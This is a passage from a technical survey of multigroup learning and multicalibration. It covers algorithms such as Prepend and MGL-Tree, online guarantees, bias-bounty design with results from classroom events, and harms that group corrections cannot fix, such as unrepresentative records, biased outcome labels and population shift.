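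Tosh and Hsu also give a method that needs only about 1/(ε²γ) cases, which is close to the best possible rate. It uses an online technique called sleeping experts, explained later in this section. It predicts by choosing at random from as many models as there were training cases, and Deng and Hsu doubt that a practical version exists.

Prepend needs so much data partly because it can overfit when it reuses the same records in every round. Like the original multicalibration algorithm, *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) reduces this risk with random noise, which it adds to each measured gain and to the threshold the gain has to pass. With n training cases, the bound on excess error then shrinks as n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Each group's bound also depends on that group's size, whereas Prepend's bounds get worse for every group when one group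 is tiny.

The improvement mostly helps larger groups. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the new bound for a group with weight μ is n^(−2/5)/μ. If that group is also the smallest, Prepend's bound is n^(−1/3)/μ^(2/3). The new bound is lower only when n is greater than 1/μ⁵. That threshold is 100,000 cases for a group with 10% of the population and ten billion for a group with 1%.

### Nested groups

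The conflicts in the worked example arise because g₁ and g₂ overlap without either containing the other. Deng and Hsu study nested groups, in which two groups overlap only if one contains the other. For example, a developer might divide people by race, then each race by sex, and then each of those groups by age.

Their method, MGL-Tree, starts with one model for everyone and works down through the groups, from broad to narrow. At each group, it compares the model inherited from the broader group with one trained only on the group's own members. It switches to the group's own model only if that model's error is lower by a margin, which is wider for groups with few training cases. A person then gets the model attached to the narrowest group they belong to. The excess error in a group with n_g training cases is at most proportional to

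√( log(|H||G|) / n_g ),

where |H| and |G| are the numbers of rival models and groups. This matches the rate of the method based on sleeping experts, but with a single tree that a developer can read.

Deng and Hsu compared MGL-Tree with Prepend on twelve census datasets, using models that ranged from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees. MGL-Tree was at least as accurate as Prepend for almost every group. For predicting employment in California, both methods mostly used models for the narrowest groups and gave nearly the same results. For predicting income in California, Prepend again used many models for the narrowest groups, some of which had too little data, while MGL-Tree often kept a model for a whole race or for everyone.

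MGL-Tree improved simple models more than complex ones, with the largest gains for decision trees only two levels deep and small gains for random forests and boosted trees. MGL-Tree is an adaptation of Prepend, so these results support the suspicion that the experiments of Globus-Harris and colleagues overstated how much their method would help a lender with a modern model, because the experiments started from a crude one.

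Nesting also limits which groups can be added later. "Women" and "people under thirty" can't both be groups in the same tree, because they overlap but neither contains the other. A newly found group such as seasonal workers would usually overlap existing groups in the same way, but a decision list can add it without changing the other groups.

### When every group has a perfect model

Learning needs much less data when, for each group, some model in H makes no mistakes, even if no single model is perfect for everyone. For this case, with a finite list of groups, Tosh and Hsu train a separate model for each group and let the models for a person's groups vote. The error within a group then shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, so doubling the number of members halves it. Tosh and Hsu also construct a case with three groups where the assumption of perfect models fails, and voting does at least 25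 points worse on one group than the best model for that group.

Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) extend the faster rate to infinite classes of groups in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*. Their method chooses any function that fits all the training data and agrees with some model in H on each group. This is empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the function with the fewest training errors, applied to an unusually large class. The class can be flexible enough to fit any set of labels, which would normally lead to severe overfitting. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only error within groups, and within each group the function matches a single model from H.

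Such a function is hard to find. The models chosen for two overlapping groups must give the same predictions for everyone in the overlap, so a choice that suits one group can rule out choices for many others. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve it efficiently in general unless P = NP. This is true even when there are few groups and it is easy to find a model that fits any one set of cases. A method that allows the models' predictions to differ and then combines them avoids this obstacle if the list of groups is short.

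| Method | Groups it covers | Extra data needed to halve the excess error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepend | Any class of limited complexity | 8 times | Needs the most data |
| Shaky Prepend | A finite list | About 6 times | Weak bound for very small groups |
| Sleeping experts, applied to a fixed sample | A finite list | 4 times | Random predictions from a very large mixture |
| MGL-Tree | Nested groups | 4 times | Excludes groups that partly overlap |
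| Empirical risk minimisation | Any class of limited complexity, with a perfect model for each group | About 2 times | NP-hard to compute |

A lender is unlikely to benefit from the faster rate in the last row, because no model can predict repayment without error. That rate is more relevant to tasks such as image recognition, where the right answer is usually clear from the input.

### Learning while cases arrive

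All these methods assume that future cases will resemble the sample. Online methods, which take cases one at a time and predict each outcome before seeing it, don't need this assumption. Their guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the sequence of cases.

Blum and Lykouris (2019) brought multigroup guarantees to this setting in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*. An expert is any rule that makes predictions, and a sleeping expert makes them only for some cases, here the members of one group. Suppose a lender has one rule for everyone, one for renters and one for self-employed applicants. All three are "awake", meaning they make a prediction, for a self-employed renter, but only the general rule is awake for a salaried homeowner. For each applicant, the learner picks one of the awake experts at random, with higher probabilities for those that have done better than the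 learner itself in the past. It adjusts these probabilities after each outcome.

The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best expert in hindsight. With N experts, the learner's regret on a group after T_g members have arrived is at most proportional to √(T_g log N), so the average regret per member is at most about √(log N / T_g). With 1,000 experts, and ignoring a constant factor, this bound is 26 percentage points after 100 members and 2.6 points after 10,000.

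Blum and Lykouris interpret this to mean that, in the long run, no group could do noticeably better by leaving and setting up its own lender with the same rules. But with standard algorithms, a group can sometimes gain by hiding some of its rules from the lender. Blum and Lykouris remove this incentive by running a separate learner for every combination of groups, which is impractical when there are many groups.

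The basic guarantee assumes that the groups and experts are fixed before the first case arrives. Blum and Lykouris note that new experts can also join later if they are treated as having been asleep until then, so the sleeping-experts method can add a newly found group. The guarantee for that group covers only the cases that arrive after it joins, and the learner gradually shifts weight to the new expert as outcomes come in. The update of Globus-Harris and colleagues instead uses past records to establish that h is better, then applies h to every member of the group from the next case onwards. This is faster if the population is stable, but riskier if it has changed since the lender collected the records.

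### When the lender sees only the loans it grants

A lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them. The algorithms of Blum and Lykouris therefore divide applicants into blocks, pick some at random and approve them regardless of their predictions, so that the lender can see the outcomes. With a million applicants, one version picks one from each block of 100, so the lender makes 10,000 loans partly to learn whether they are repaid.

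They offer three versions of this approach, each with a different weakness. Below, T is the total number of applicants, k is the number of groups, and logarithmic factors are omitted.

| Version | Regret on a group | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A separate learner for each combination of groups | 2^(k/3) × T_g^(2/3) | The factor is about 10 for ten groups and about 1,000 for thirty |
| Sleeping experts with blocks of fixed length | T^(1/6) × T_g^(1/2) | With a million applicants, no useful guarantee for groups of 100 or fewer |
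| Sleeping experts with blocks that adapt to group sizes | k × T_g^(3/4) | Slow improvement as a group grows |

They show that when the learner incurs a penalty for each outcome it sees, its expected regret on a group can't grow more slowly than T_g^(2/3), even if that group overlaps with no other. It was unclear whether any efficient algorithm could reach that rate for overlapping groups.

Sleeping experts also need a list of groups. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024) handles collections too large to list, even infinite ones, by using standard training software to search them. No efficient algorithm can do this against every possible adversary. The method therefore assumes that the adversary can't choose each case exactly, so who arrives is always partly random. Its regret bound rises as that randomness shrinks.

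### The limits of online multicalibration

Calibration also has an online version, in which a forecaster scores each case before seeing its outcome. To measure the error, an auditor finds, for each score, the difference between the total of the scores and the total of the outcomes across the cases given that score, then adds up the sizes of these differences.

Even a forecaster who knows the true probability of every outcome has some error on this measure. Suppose the forecaster rounds each probability to one of m values. Over T cases, rounding contributes an error of up to about T/m. Random variation adds further error. If each value is used T/m times, its predicted and actual totals will differ by roughly √(T/m), and these differences add up to about √(mT) across the m values. With a million cases and 100 values, each source contributes about 10,000, so the total is about 20,000, or two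 percentage points per case. In general, the best choice of m gives a total error that grows as T^(2/3).

For calibration without groups, a forecaster can do very slightly better by shifting some predictions away from the true chances so that errors cancel. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that this no longer works once the guarantee has to cover groups. The proof needs only three groups: cases where the forecast is clearly too high, clearly too low, or about right. Shifting predictions often builds up a consistent bias in one of the first two groups, while shifting them rarely lets chance error build up in the third. Either way, the total error over T predictions grows at least as fast as T^(2/3).

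These three groups depend on the forecasts. If groups depend only on the inputs, as they do elsewhere in this account, a fixed number of them makes the problem no harder in the long run, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of groups. But the same limit applies to some collections of groups whose number grows very slowly, roughly with the cube of log T. Existing algorithms achieve T^(2/3) apart from logarithmic factors, so in these settings even the best possible algorithm needs about eight times as many cases to halve the average error.

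In the sequences used for the proof, the forecaster can read the true probability of each outcome directly from the inputs, so the remaining error comes from randomness in the outcomes. An auditor monitoring a live system should allow for this randomness before attributing error to the model.

### Groups that emerge from the data

In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) study online calibration for groups that nobody has defined. They assume that the population is a mixture of several types of people, each with its own typical pattern of features. An individual's type is uncertain, so one of their measures assigns each error to the person's most likely type, and another divides the error among all types in proportion to their probabilities.

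Dai and colleagues calibrate the predictions for every plausible way of dividing the population at once. Their error grows as T^(1/2), even when the clusters overlap too much to be told apart reliably. Finding the clusters first and then making predictions for each one gives an error that grows as T^(2/3), and it works only if the clusters are well separated. The T^(1/2) rate is consistent with the lower bound for multicalibration because Dai and colleagues assume that all cases come from one unchanging population, and they measure the largest gap at any score rather than the sum of all the gaps.

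The method protects a group nobody has named only if its members form a cluster. Seasonal workers might not form one if their incomes, debts and ages vary as much as everyone else's. A lender would then still need someone to notice that the model works badly for these workers.

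## Inviting outsiders to find badly served groups

Seasonal workers, and the advisers who help them apply for loans, may notice that a lender's model treats them badly long before the lender does. A bias bounty rewards outsiders for reporting such groups. The idea comes from bug bounties, in which software companies pay people who find security flaws. Globus-Harris and colleagues designed their update rule for a bounty that could run for years, in which software checks every proposal instead of human judges.

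### What participants receive and submit

Participants in this kind of bounty receive training data and access to the current model's predictions. They can search for a group by any method, from following a hunch to running an algorithm. They submit a pair (g, h), where g is a group and h is a model they believe predicts better for its members. The organiser tests the pair on a holdout set that participants cannot see and measures μΔ, the group's share of the data times the reduction in its error. If μΔ passes a threshold, the organiser adds the pair to the model, makes any repairs that earlier groups need, and publishes the new version for others to improve on.

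Participants have to define the group by a rule that also applies to new people, since a list of the model's past mistakes may not show any pattern. They also have to supply a model that does better on that group, because some groups are hard for every model. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of blurry images. Suppose a face recognition system gets 30% of blurry photographs wrong and 2% of sharp ones. If the blur has destroyed the details that distinguish one face from another, no model can close that gap. But if a rival model gets only 20% of the same blurry photographs wrong, at least ten percentage points of the error are avoidable, and the organiser can use the rival model to avoid them.

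This requirement excludes people who know that a model predicts poorly for them but cannot train a better one. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest tools that would help. A participant could mark some bad predictions and let software learn a rule that describes them, or name a group and let software train a model for it.

### Paying for improvements

Each accepted pair lowers overall error by μΔ, so an organiser who pays in proportion to μΔ pays a fixed price for each point of error removed. Error cannot fall below zero, so the total payment is limited. If the lender's model starts with an error rate of 10% and the lender pays $10,000 per percentage point, it will owe at most $100,000, however many people take part. The limit also holds when the lender pays for gains measured on the holdout set, because those gains add up to the fall in error on that set. Participants earn nothing extra by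 splitting one improvement into several.

The drawback is that improvements for small groups earn small rewards. Halving the 40% error rate for the young self-employed applicants, who make up 6% of all applicants, would earn $12,000. The same improvement for a group a tenth of that size would earn $1,200, though it might take just as much work to find. An organiser could add a fixed bonus for each accepted proposal. The total payout would still be limited, because the number of acceptances is limited, but participants would have a reason to split one improvement into several proposals.

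### Checking thousands of proposals on one holdout set

To limit the overfitting that comes from reusing a holdout set, Globus-Harris and colleagues tell participants only whether each proposal passed.

The checker accepts a proposal if its measured gain is at least 3ε/4, where ε is the tolerance. If every measurement is within ε/4 of the true gain, accepted proposals have a true gain of at least ε/2, and rejected ones have a true gain below ε. With ε = 0.05, the checker requires a measured gain of at least 3.75 percentage points, and the limit of 2/ε updates means it can accept at most 40 proposals.

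The difficulty is to show that every measurement is accurate even when participants learn from earlier answers. The argument has three steps, with δ as the acceptable chance that any measurement is too far off:

1. For a single proposal written in advance, the measured gain is an average over independent records. By Hoeffding's inequality, 32 ln(2/δ)/ε² records are enough. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is about 47,000.
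2. For 10,000 proposals written in advance, the organiser divides δ among them. The requirement rises only to about 165,000, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of proposals.
3. When participants adapt, their next proposal can depend on the holdout set only through the answers so far. Each possible history of answers therefore leads to one particular next proposal, and it is enough to cover every proposal that any history could produce.

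Without a limit on acceptances, 10,000 yes-or-no answers could form 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ histories, a number with more than 3,000 digits. With at most 40 acceptances there are no more than 10,000⁴⁰, a number with 161 digits. For U proposals, the resulting requirement is

n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³.

The table compares this bound with those the same calculation gives for proposals written in advance and for histories with unlimited acceptances, again with ε and δ both set to 0.05.

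| Number of proposals | Written in advance | Adaptive, at most 40 acceptances | Adaptive, unlimited acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 165,000 records | 6.7 million | 89 million |
| 1,000,000 | 224,000 records | 9.1 million | 8.9 billion |

Accepting a hundred times as many proposals therefore takes only about 36% more data. The bound also does not depend on how complicated g and h are, so participants can name groups from outside any class the developer fixed beforehand.

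Verifying small gains takes much more data. Even a perfect model for the young self-employed applicants would lower the lender's overall error by only 2.4 points, so the checker would reject it at ε = 0.05. To accept a model that halves their error, a gain of 1.2 points, the lender would have to reduce ε to 0.016. With 10,000 proposals, it would then need about 205 million holdout records. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that adding random noise to the checks would reduce the requirement by a factor of √(1/ε), which is about 4.5 at ε = 0.05 if constants are ignored. The bound covers the worst case, in which participants do everything they can to exploit the holdout set, so a bounty with less data may still work well, though without this guarantee.

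### A class event in 2022

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified bounty in an undergraduate course at the University of Pennsylvania in spring 2022. The course required only introductory programming, and its 83 students formed 36 teams. Each team received a self-contained notebook with one of two census datasets and improved its own copy of the model, so teams did not build on one another's work. The organisers also left out the protection against reuse of the holdout data, and the notebook showed the holdout error for every proposal, whether or not it passed.

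Nearly all the most successful teams combined their own judgement with automated methods. Many had software go through the features one or two at a time, looking for values where the model did badly, and then trained a new model on the people with those values. Teams that relied entirely on algorithms reduced error less. One of the best teams made fifteen updates, including these:

| Update | Group | Share of people | Group error before and after | Overall error after |
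|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 27.96% |
| 1 | Men | 52.4% | 28.7% to 17.3% | 22.03% |
| 2 | Women | 47.6% | 27.2% to 16.6% | 16.98% |
| 3 | Non-white people aged 17 to 24 | 5.3% | 4.5% to 4.1% | 16.96% |
| 5 | Self-employed, unincorporated | 8.8% | 22.6% to 22.1% | 16.90% |
| 7 | Supervisors of office staff | 0.7% | 30.7% to 26.6% | 16.83% |
| 15 | Found by a classifier trained on the model's errors | 0.1% | 56% to 32% | 16.68% |

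The first two updates produced 97% of the improvement. Men and women together make up the whole dataset, so these updates replaced the starting model for everyone and did not reveal a group that the starting model served unusually badly. The third group already had a much lower error rate than the population. Such a bounty rewards people for finding groups that a model could serve better, which need not be the groups it serves worst.

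The other thirteen updates lowered overall error by 0.30 points in total, an average of about 0.02 points each. The theorem has no practical use for gains this small. Even a tolerance of 0.05 points would require 6.7 trillion holdout records for 10,000 proposals, and most of these updates would still be too small to pass.

Some of the groups may be chance patterns. The percentages in the team's record are consistent with a holdout set of about 29,500 people, in which the last group has 25 members and the model's errors on that group fell from 14 to 8. Six fewer errors is weak evidence of a real improvement, because the holdout set was unprotected and the group was built from the model's own mistakes.

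### A shared model in 2023

In a larger event in spring 2023, teams worked together to improve a single model. According to *Diversified Ensembling*, 139 students in 45 or 46 teams (the paper gives both numbers) had just over a month to predict the incomes of people in southern US states who earned up to $100,000. The organisers used 70% of 485,906 census records for training, 15% to check proposals and 15% for a final test. Teams could see the training data and the shared model's predictions on them, but not the other records.

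Each proposal went to two models, a shared one and the team's own. The shared model started as a fairly accurate set of boosted trees, while each team's own model at first did little more than predict the average income. Course grades depended mainly on the team's own model because the organisers expected improvements to the shared one to become hard to find.

The teams submitted 6,914 proposals, of which 3,137 came from one team that had automated its search. Only 20, from eleven teams, were accepted into the shared model. The shared model's final error on the test data was 17,010.49, compared with 17,012.32 for the best team's model. The paper calls these figures squared errors, but the assignment specified root mean squared error, which fits incomes of this size much better. If they are root mean squared errors, a typical prediction was off by about $17,000 and the shared model's lead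 was less than $2.

The shared model's lead had been about $48 on the records used to check proposals. Its error was $110 higher on the test data than on those records, while the errors of the ten best teams' models rose by $41 to $79. This suggests that the shared model had partly overfitted to the checking records. It had also started from a much better model than the teams' models had, so its narrow win is weak evidence about the value of pooling the teams' work.

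The results for individual groups are more encouraging. After a group joined the shared model, its error on the test data generally did not rise again. The exceptions were a group with less than 1% of the records, whose error rose slightly, and a group with less than 0.1%, whose error rose more clearly. The smaller group would have had fewer than 73 people in the test data. Some groups' errors also changed substantially while the overall error barely changed.

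Excluding the team with 3,137 proposals, groups that students chose by hand had an acceptance rate of 25.8%, compared with 13.6% for groups found automatically. These rates must mostly describe the teams' own models, since only about one in 200 of the remaining proposals were accepted for the shared model. Of those 19 accepted proposals, three were automated. About a fifth of the proposals were automated, so this is close to what one would expect if both kinds did equally well. The experiment therefore supports human judgement for improving a crude model, but not clearly for improving a good one.

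Human judgement also misled some teams. About 85% of teams used what they knew about income to choose groups, and when they chose by sex, they picked women 96% of the time. Many reasoned that discrimination lowers women's pay. But a model trained on records that include sex can learn that women earn less and predict their incomes accurately, so a low-income group does not necessarily have high errors.

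Other groups were probably mistakes. All 95 proposals that used the question about hearing difficulties selected people without such difficulties, who make up nearly 98% of the data. Students may have misread the census coding, in which 1 means "yes" and 2 means "no".

### Rules for running a bounty

The acceptance threshold is hard to choose in advance. When the organisers of the 2023 event replayed the competition, the final model was less accurate with a higher threshold and overfitted with a lower one. They recommend trying several values with a small group of trusted users before opening a bounty to the public.

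They also recommend daily and overall limits on submissions. The automated team submitted so many proposals that other teams had to wait in a long queue, in effect an accidental denial-of-service attack. Limits would also reduce overfitting and encourage participants to check their work. Of 222 updates that covered the whole dataset, 42 used complicated conditions that happened to include everyone.

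Organisers should be careful about what they reveal. In 2023 they announced the size of each accepted gain and displayed a leaderboard based on the checking records. Both gave participants more information than the yes-or-no answers the theorem allows. Keeping a separate test set unused until the end, as those organisers did, at least shows how much of the measured improvement is real.

Checking a proposal means running a stranger's code, so the 2023 organisers ran submissions in isolated containers, one of which had no internet access and scanned each model for suspicious instructions. *Diversified Ensembling* also recommends that participants in a public bounty sign a legal agreement. Strict checks can reject honest work. For example, students who used different software versions often received "security" errors. Distributing a standard software environment at the start would avoid most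 of these errors.

Scanning the code does not rule out all abuse. A participant could submit a model that predicts well for a group but approves anyone who enters a particular combination of answers on the form. If nobody in the holdout set has that combination, the measured gain will look normal. A lender would be wise to review accepted models before using them for real decisions, though this makes the process slower and less automatic.

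Rewards may need to rise over time. One team made the first seven updates to the shared model in 2023, and later improvements were harder to find and smaller. *Diversified Ensembling* suggests raising the reward per unit of improvement as updates accumulate or time passes. The organiser would have to cap that rate to keep the total payment predictable. A rising rate also gives participants a reason to hold back good proposals, though they risk someone else submitting the same group first.

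### Contests with human judges

The best-known bias bounty, which Twitter ran in the summer of 2021, worked very differently. Users had complained in 2020 that the software Twitter used to crop photographs favoured white faces over black ones, and the company's own study confirmed that the software did not treat everyone equally. Twitter (2021) shared the model and the cropping code and gave the public a week to look for further harms. Participants submitted a written case with code to reproduce their findings, and four judges scored the entries.

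The winning entries identified several further kinds of bias, which The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) summarises in its title. These findings would have been hard to verify in an automated bounty, which needs a correct outcome for every case, because there is no record of which part of a photograph a viewer ought to see. The best remedy may also be something other than a new model. Twitter concluded that people should decide whether to crop an image, and began showing standard photographs uncropped.

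*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes a scoring guide that gave more points for harms that were severe, likely or affected many users. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected in a report that counting users discourages people from investigating harms to small groups, such as trans people. Payment in proportion to μΔ has the same effect. The League also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores and for giving nothing to the users who had first raised the problem. Five entries won a total of $7,000, and about 25 other participants received no money.

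Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounties in November 2024 and found only four other programmes:

| Programme | Task | Prizes | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels skin tone, perceived gender and age in artificial faces | $16,000 | None found |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find biased answers from a language model in a chat window | $24,000 | Winner, with examples of biased answers |
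| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Test customers' language models privately | Varies with the bias found | None reported |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Three contests, on harmful chatbot output, extremist images and tree planting | About $10,000 each | Winners |

The winner of the Department of Defense contest found that the language model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Kucenko and colleagues report no measured improvement in a deployed model from any of the programmes. Twitter was still the only company to have held a public bounty for its own AI tool.

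Companies have reason to hesitate, because a bounty can look like an admission of bias and staff may have to sort through many weak reports. Automatic checking helps only with the sorting. Participants also take risks. At a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties, some worried that reporting a harm might force them to reveal their sexuality. The workshop's organisers argued that affected communities should own these programmes, because a company that judges complaints about its own product has a conflict of interest.

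Most winners had technical backgrounds, even though four of the five programmes were open to the public. Humane Intelligence has tried to widen participation by offering beginners' categories and, in one contest, a category for written proposals.

The same organisation has since moved towards automatic scoring. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026), a $10,000 contest scheduled to run from August to October 2026, asked participants to work with maps and data on climate risk. Humane Intelligence used it to test software that measures disparities in the entries. The contest page lists the data that define the groups, including an index of social vulnerability and a classification of urban and rural areas. Standardised scoring makes entries easier to compare, but the organisers had already chosen the groups.

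## Harms that correcting more groups does not repair

Bias bounties and multicalibration can fix only errors that appear in the developer's own records. Globus-Harris and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their bias bounty framework. If the records leave people out, lack useful inputs or contain the wrong outcomes, a model can pass every check run on them and still treat a group badly.

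### People missing from the records

Suppose 2% of a lender's past applicants were seasonal workers, and nearly all of them already had an account with the lender. The model's error rate for them is 10%. After an advertising campaign, seasonal workers without an account begin to apply, and the model is wrong about 35% of them. The holdout set comes from the old records and contains almost none of these new applicants, so the measured error for seasonal workers stays at 10%. A larger holdout set from the same records would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 35%.

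The lender can look for gaps in its records by comparing them with an outside count, such as a census or this month's applications. If seasonal workers without accounts make up 0.1% of the records and 8% of new applications, the error rate measured on the records is a poor estimate of the model's error rate for those workers.

Correcting the model is harder. Suppose an advice centre sends the lender 300 cases, and the model was wrong about 45% of them. The centre hears mostly from people with complaints, so that figure may be far too high. A bounty organiser would normally check it against the holdout set, but here the holdout set has no comparable records. Globus-Harris and colleagues leave this as an open problem. The lender's best option is probably to collect its own random sample of these applicants, including some it would otherwise refuse, and to withhold part of it from whoever proposes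 the correction.

Adding records from elsewhere is quicker but can worsen a model's performance for some groups. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested this with intensive care data. Performance for white and black patients changed in line with overall performance, but for patients in the "Other" category it fell almost every time. More records make estimates more precise, but records from a different population can also make the model fit the patients it will serve less well. A developer therefore has to measure performance for each group again after adding data, even when overall accuracy improves.

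### Inputs that predict poorly for a group

A group can be well represented in the data and still have a high error rate because the inputs carry little information about its members. An error rate that stays high after many capable searchers have tried to lower it suggests a problem with the data, but the cause could be too few records, the wrong inputs, or outcomes that depend largely on chance.

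A learning curve can help separate these explanations. The lender trains models on a quarter, a half and all of its records for self-employed applicants and compares the models' errors on held-out cases. If the error falls from 30% to 26% to 23%, more records will probably help, but if it stays at 30% for several kinds of model, more records of the same kind probably won't.

Ye and Li show that a correction can do little without the right input. When they withheld sex and ethnicity from both the model and the correction in their simulation, boosting barely reduced the average errors within groups, even with flexible trees.

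In the simulation, race and gender shift the outcome by −0.7 for white men, +0.8 for black women and +0.5 for black men, compared with white women. Suppose the four groups are equally large and the other features carry no information about group membership. The average shift is then 0.15, and a model that cannot use race or gender can do no better than add 0.15 to everyone's prediction. Its predictions are 0.85 too high for white men and 0.65 too low for black women, and further rounds of boosting cannot change that. When the correction could use race and gender, even adding one constant per group helped.

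A developer can test a new input before asking everyone for it. The lender might collect rent histories from a few thousand self-employed applicants, train one model with the histories and one without, and compare them on held-out cases. But members of the group that the model serves badly still have to hand over more personal information to get predictions as good as everyone else's.

### Outcomes recorded with a bias

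More data and better inputs do not help if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. US hospitals and insurers, for example, use risk scores to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' future healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score, although the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

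A multicalibrated model would have the same fault. Let y be the recorded outcome and z the outcome that matters, here the need for care. Multicalibration makes the average of y equal to p among members of group g with score p. The average need of these people is therefore

E[z | f(x) = p, g(x) = 1] = p + E[z − y | f(x) = p, g(x) = 1].

The last term is how much the records understate need. If it is larger for black patients, they need more care than white patients with the same score, however well the scores match the records.

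Adding race to the group class can even make matters worse. Suppose there are equal numbers of white and black patients, half of each group needs extra care, and the model has no other information that distinguishes one patient from another. Of the patients in need, 90% of the white patients and 60% of the black patients go on to have high costs. Nobody else does. The programme admits anyone whose predicted chance of high costs is above 0.35. Without race, the model predicts 0.375 for every patient, so the programme admits them all. With race, it predicts 0.45 for white patients and 0.30 for black patients, so the programme excludes every black patient, including those who need care.

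| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need extra care | 50% | 50% |
| Have high recorded costs | 45% | 30% |
| Score without using race | 0.375 (admitted) | 0.375 (admitted) |
| Score after multicalibration by race | 0.45 (admitted) | 0.30 (refused) |

An auditor who checks the first set of scores by race finds them too low for white patients and too high for black patients. The corrected scores have a lower squared error and pass the holdout test, because the holdout set also records costs, but using them excludes every black patient from the programme.

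Finding this kind of bias requires a second measure of the outcome from a different source, such as the records of chronic illness that Obermeyer and colleagues used. The best remedy is to predict something closer to what matters. When they worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, the excess illness among black patients at a given score fell by 84%. Multicalibration becomes useful again once the developer has such an outcome to predict. Without one, requiring equal rates can help, as in the earlier example of misrecorded repayments, but only if the developer has good reason to believe that the groups' true rates are equal.

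### Populations that change after deployment

Even a model trained on accurate and representative records can become inaccurate when the population changes. Multicalibration protects against one kind of change, called covariate shift, in which the mix of people changes but people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome as before.

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples, with equal numbers of homeowners (80% of whom repay) and renters (60% of whom repay), opens branches in a city where 80% of applicants rent. If repayment rates within the two groups stay the same, the overall rate in that city is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%, down from 70%. A score of 0.7 for everyone is then 0.06 too high on average. Scores of 0.8 for homeowners and 0.6 for renters average 0.64, so they remain correct without retraining.

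The general argument uses a weight w(x), which is the frequency of input x in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. In the example, w is 0.4 for homeowners and 1.6 for renters. Under covariate shift,

E_new[y − f(x)] = E_old[w(x)(y − f(x))].

The right-hand side is small if the scores are right on average for each group in a set and w is close to a weighted sum of those groups' membership rules. Michael Kim and colleagues called this property universal adaptability in 2022, and Ye and Li prove a more general version. The lender doesn't need to know in advance which city it will expand into, as long as its group class can describe the change.

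Keeping the scores accurate for groups within the new population also requires accuracy for smaller groups in the old one. For the lender's average scores to be correct for people under thirty in the new city, its old scores must be right for young renters and young homeowners separately, because errors that cancelled out in the old mix may not cancel out in the new one. The larger errors allowed for small groups also carry over. With ε = 0.01, the scores of a group that made up 2% of the old population could be wrong by 50 percentage points, even if that group makes up all of the new population.

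The evidence that multicalibrated models transfer to new populations is encouraging but limited. Ye and Li cite earlier studies in which these models did as well as, and often better than, methods that reweight old records to resemble the new population. In their own 2026 experiments, tree-based corrections reduced errors much more than constant or linear ones when the population shifted in complicated ways. These experiments used simulated data, so they show that the theory can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often real population shifts meet those assumptions.

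Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, studies a developer who has outcomes for old cases but only inputs for new ones. A standard bound for this situation is

new error ≤ old error + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy is the largest increase, from old cases to new ones, in how often the model disagrees with any rule in a chosen class. The term λ is the lowest total of old and new error rates that any single rule in the class can achieve. Stavropoulos proves that a suitable multiaccurate model removes the first term, apart from a small tolerance ε:

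new error ≤ discrepancy + λ + ε.

The bound follows from comparing the model with r, the rule with the lowest total error. The model can be wrong about a new case only if it disagrees with r or r is wrong. Multiaccuracy ensures that the model disagrees with r on old cases at most about as often as the true outcomes do, and the true outcomes disagree with r at r's old error rate. On new cases, the model's rate of disagreement with r is higher by at most the discrepancy. Adding r's error rate on new cases gives the bound.

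If the lender's model and the best rule are each wrong on 10% of old cases, the best rule is also wrong on 10% of new cases, and the discrepancy is two points, the standard guarantee is 10 + 2 + 20 = 32%. The new guarantee is 22%, still more than twice the best rule's error.

The lender also cannot generally estimate λ without outcomes from the new population. In a recession, applicants may look the same as before while fewer of them repay. The discrepancy then stays at zero while λ rises, and the lender cannot detect the rise from the new applications.

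Sometimes a developer knows how the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose the renters' repayment rate falls from 60% to 50%, while the distribution of inputs stays the same among those who repay and among those who default. Bayes' rule then multiplies each renter's odds of repaying by (0.5/0.5)/(0.6/0.4), or two-thirds. A score of 0.9 becomes about 0.86, and a score of 0.4 becomes about 0.31.

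When base rates change differently by race or sex, the developer needs to know who belongs to each group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) notes that its corrections therefore raise privacy concerns. It also warns developers against blaming changed base rates for unfairness that has other causes. The surest protection is to keep collecting outcomes after deployment, including those of some randomly approved applicants.

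### Corrupted records

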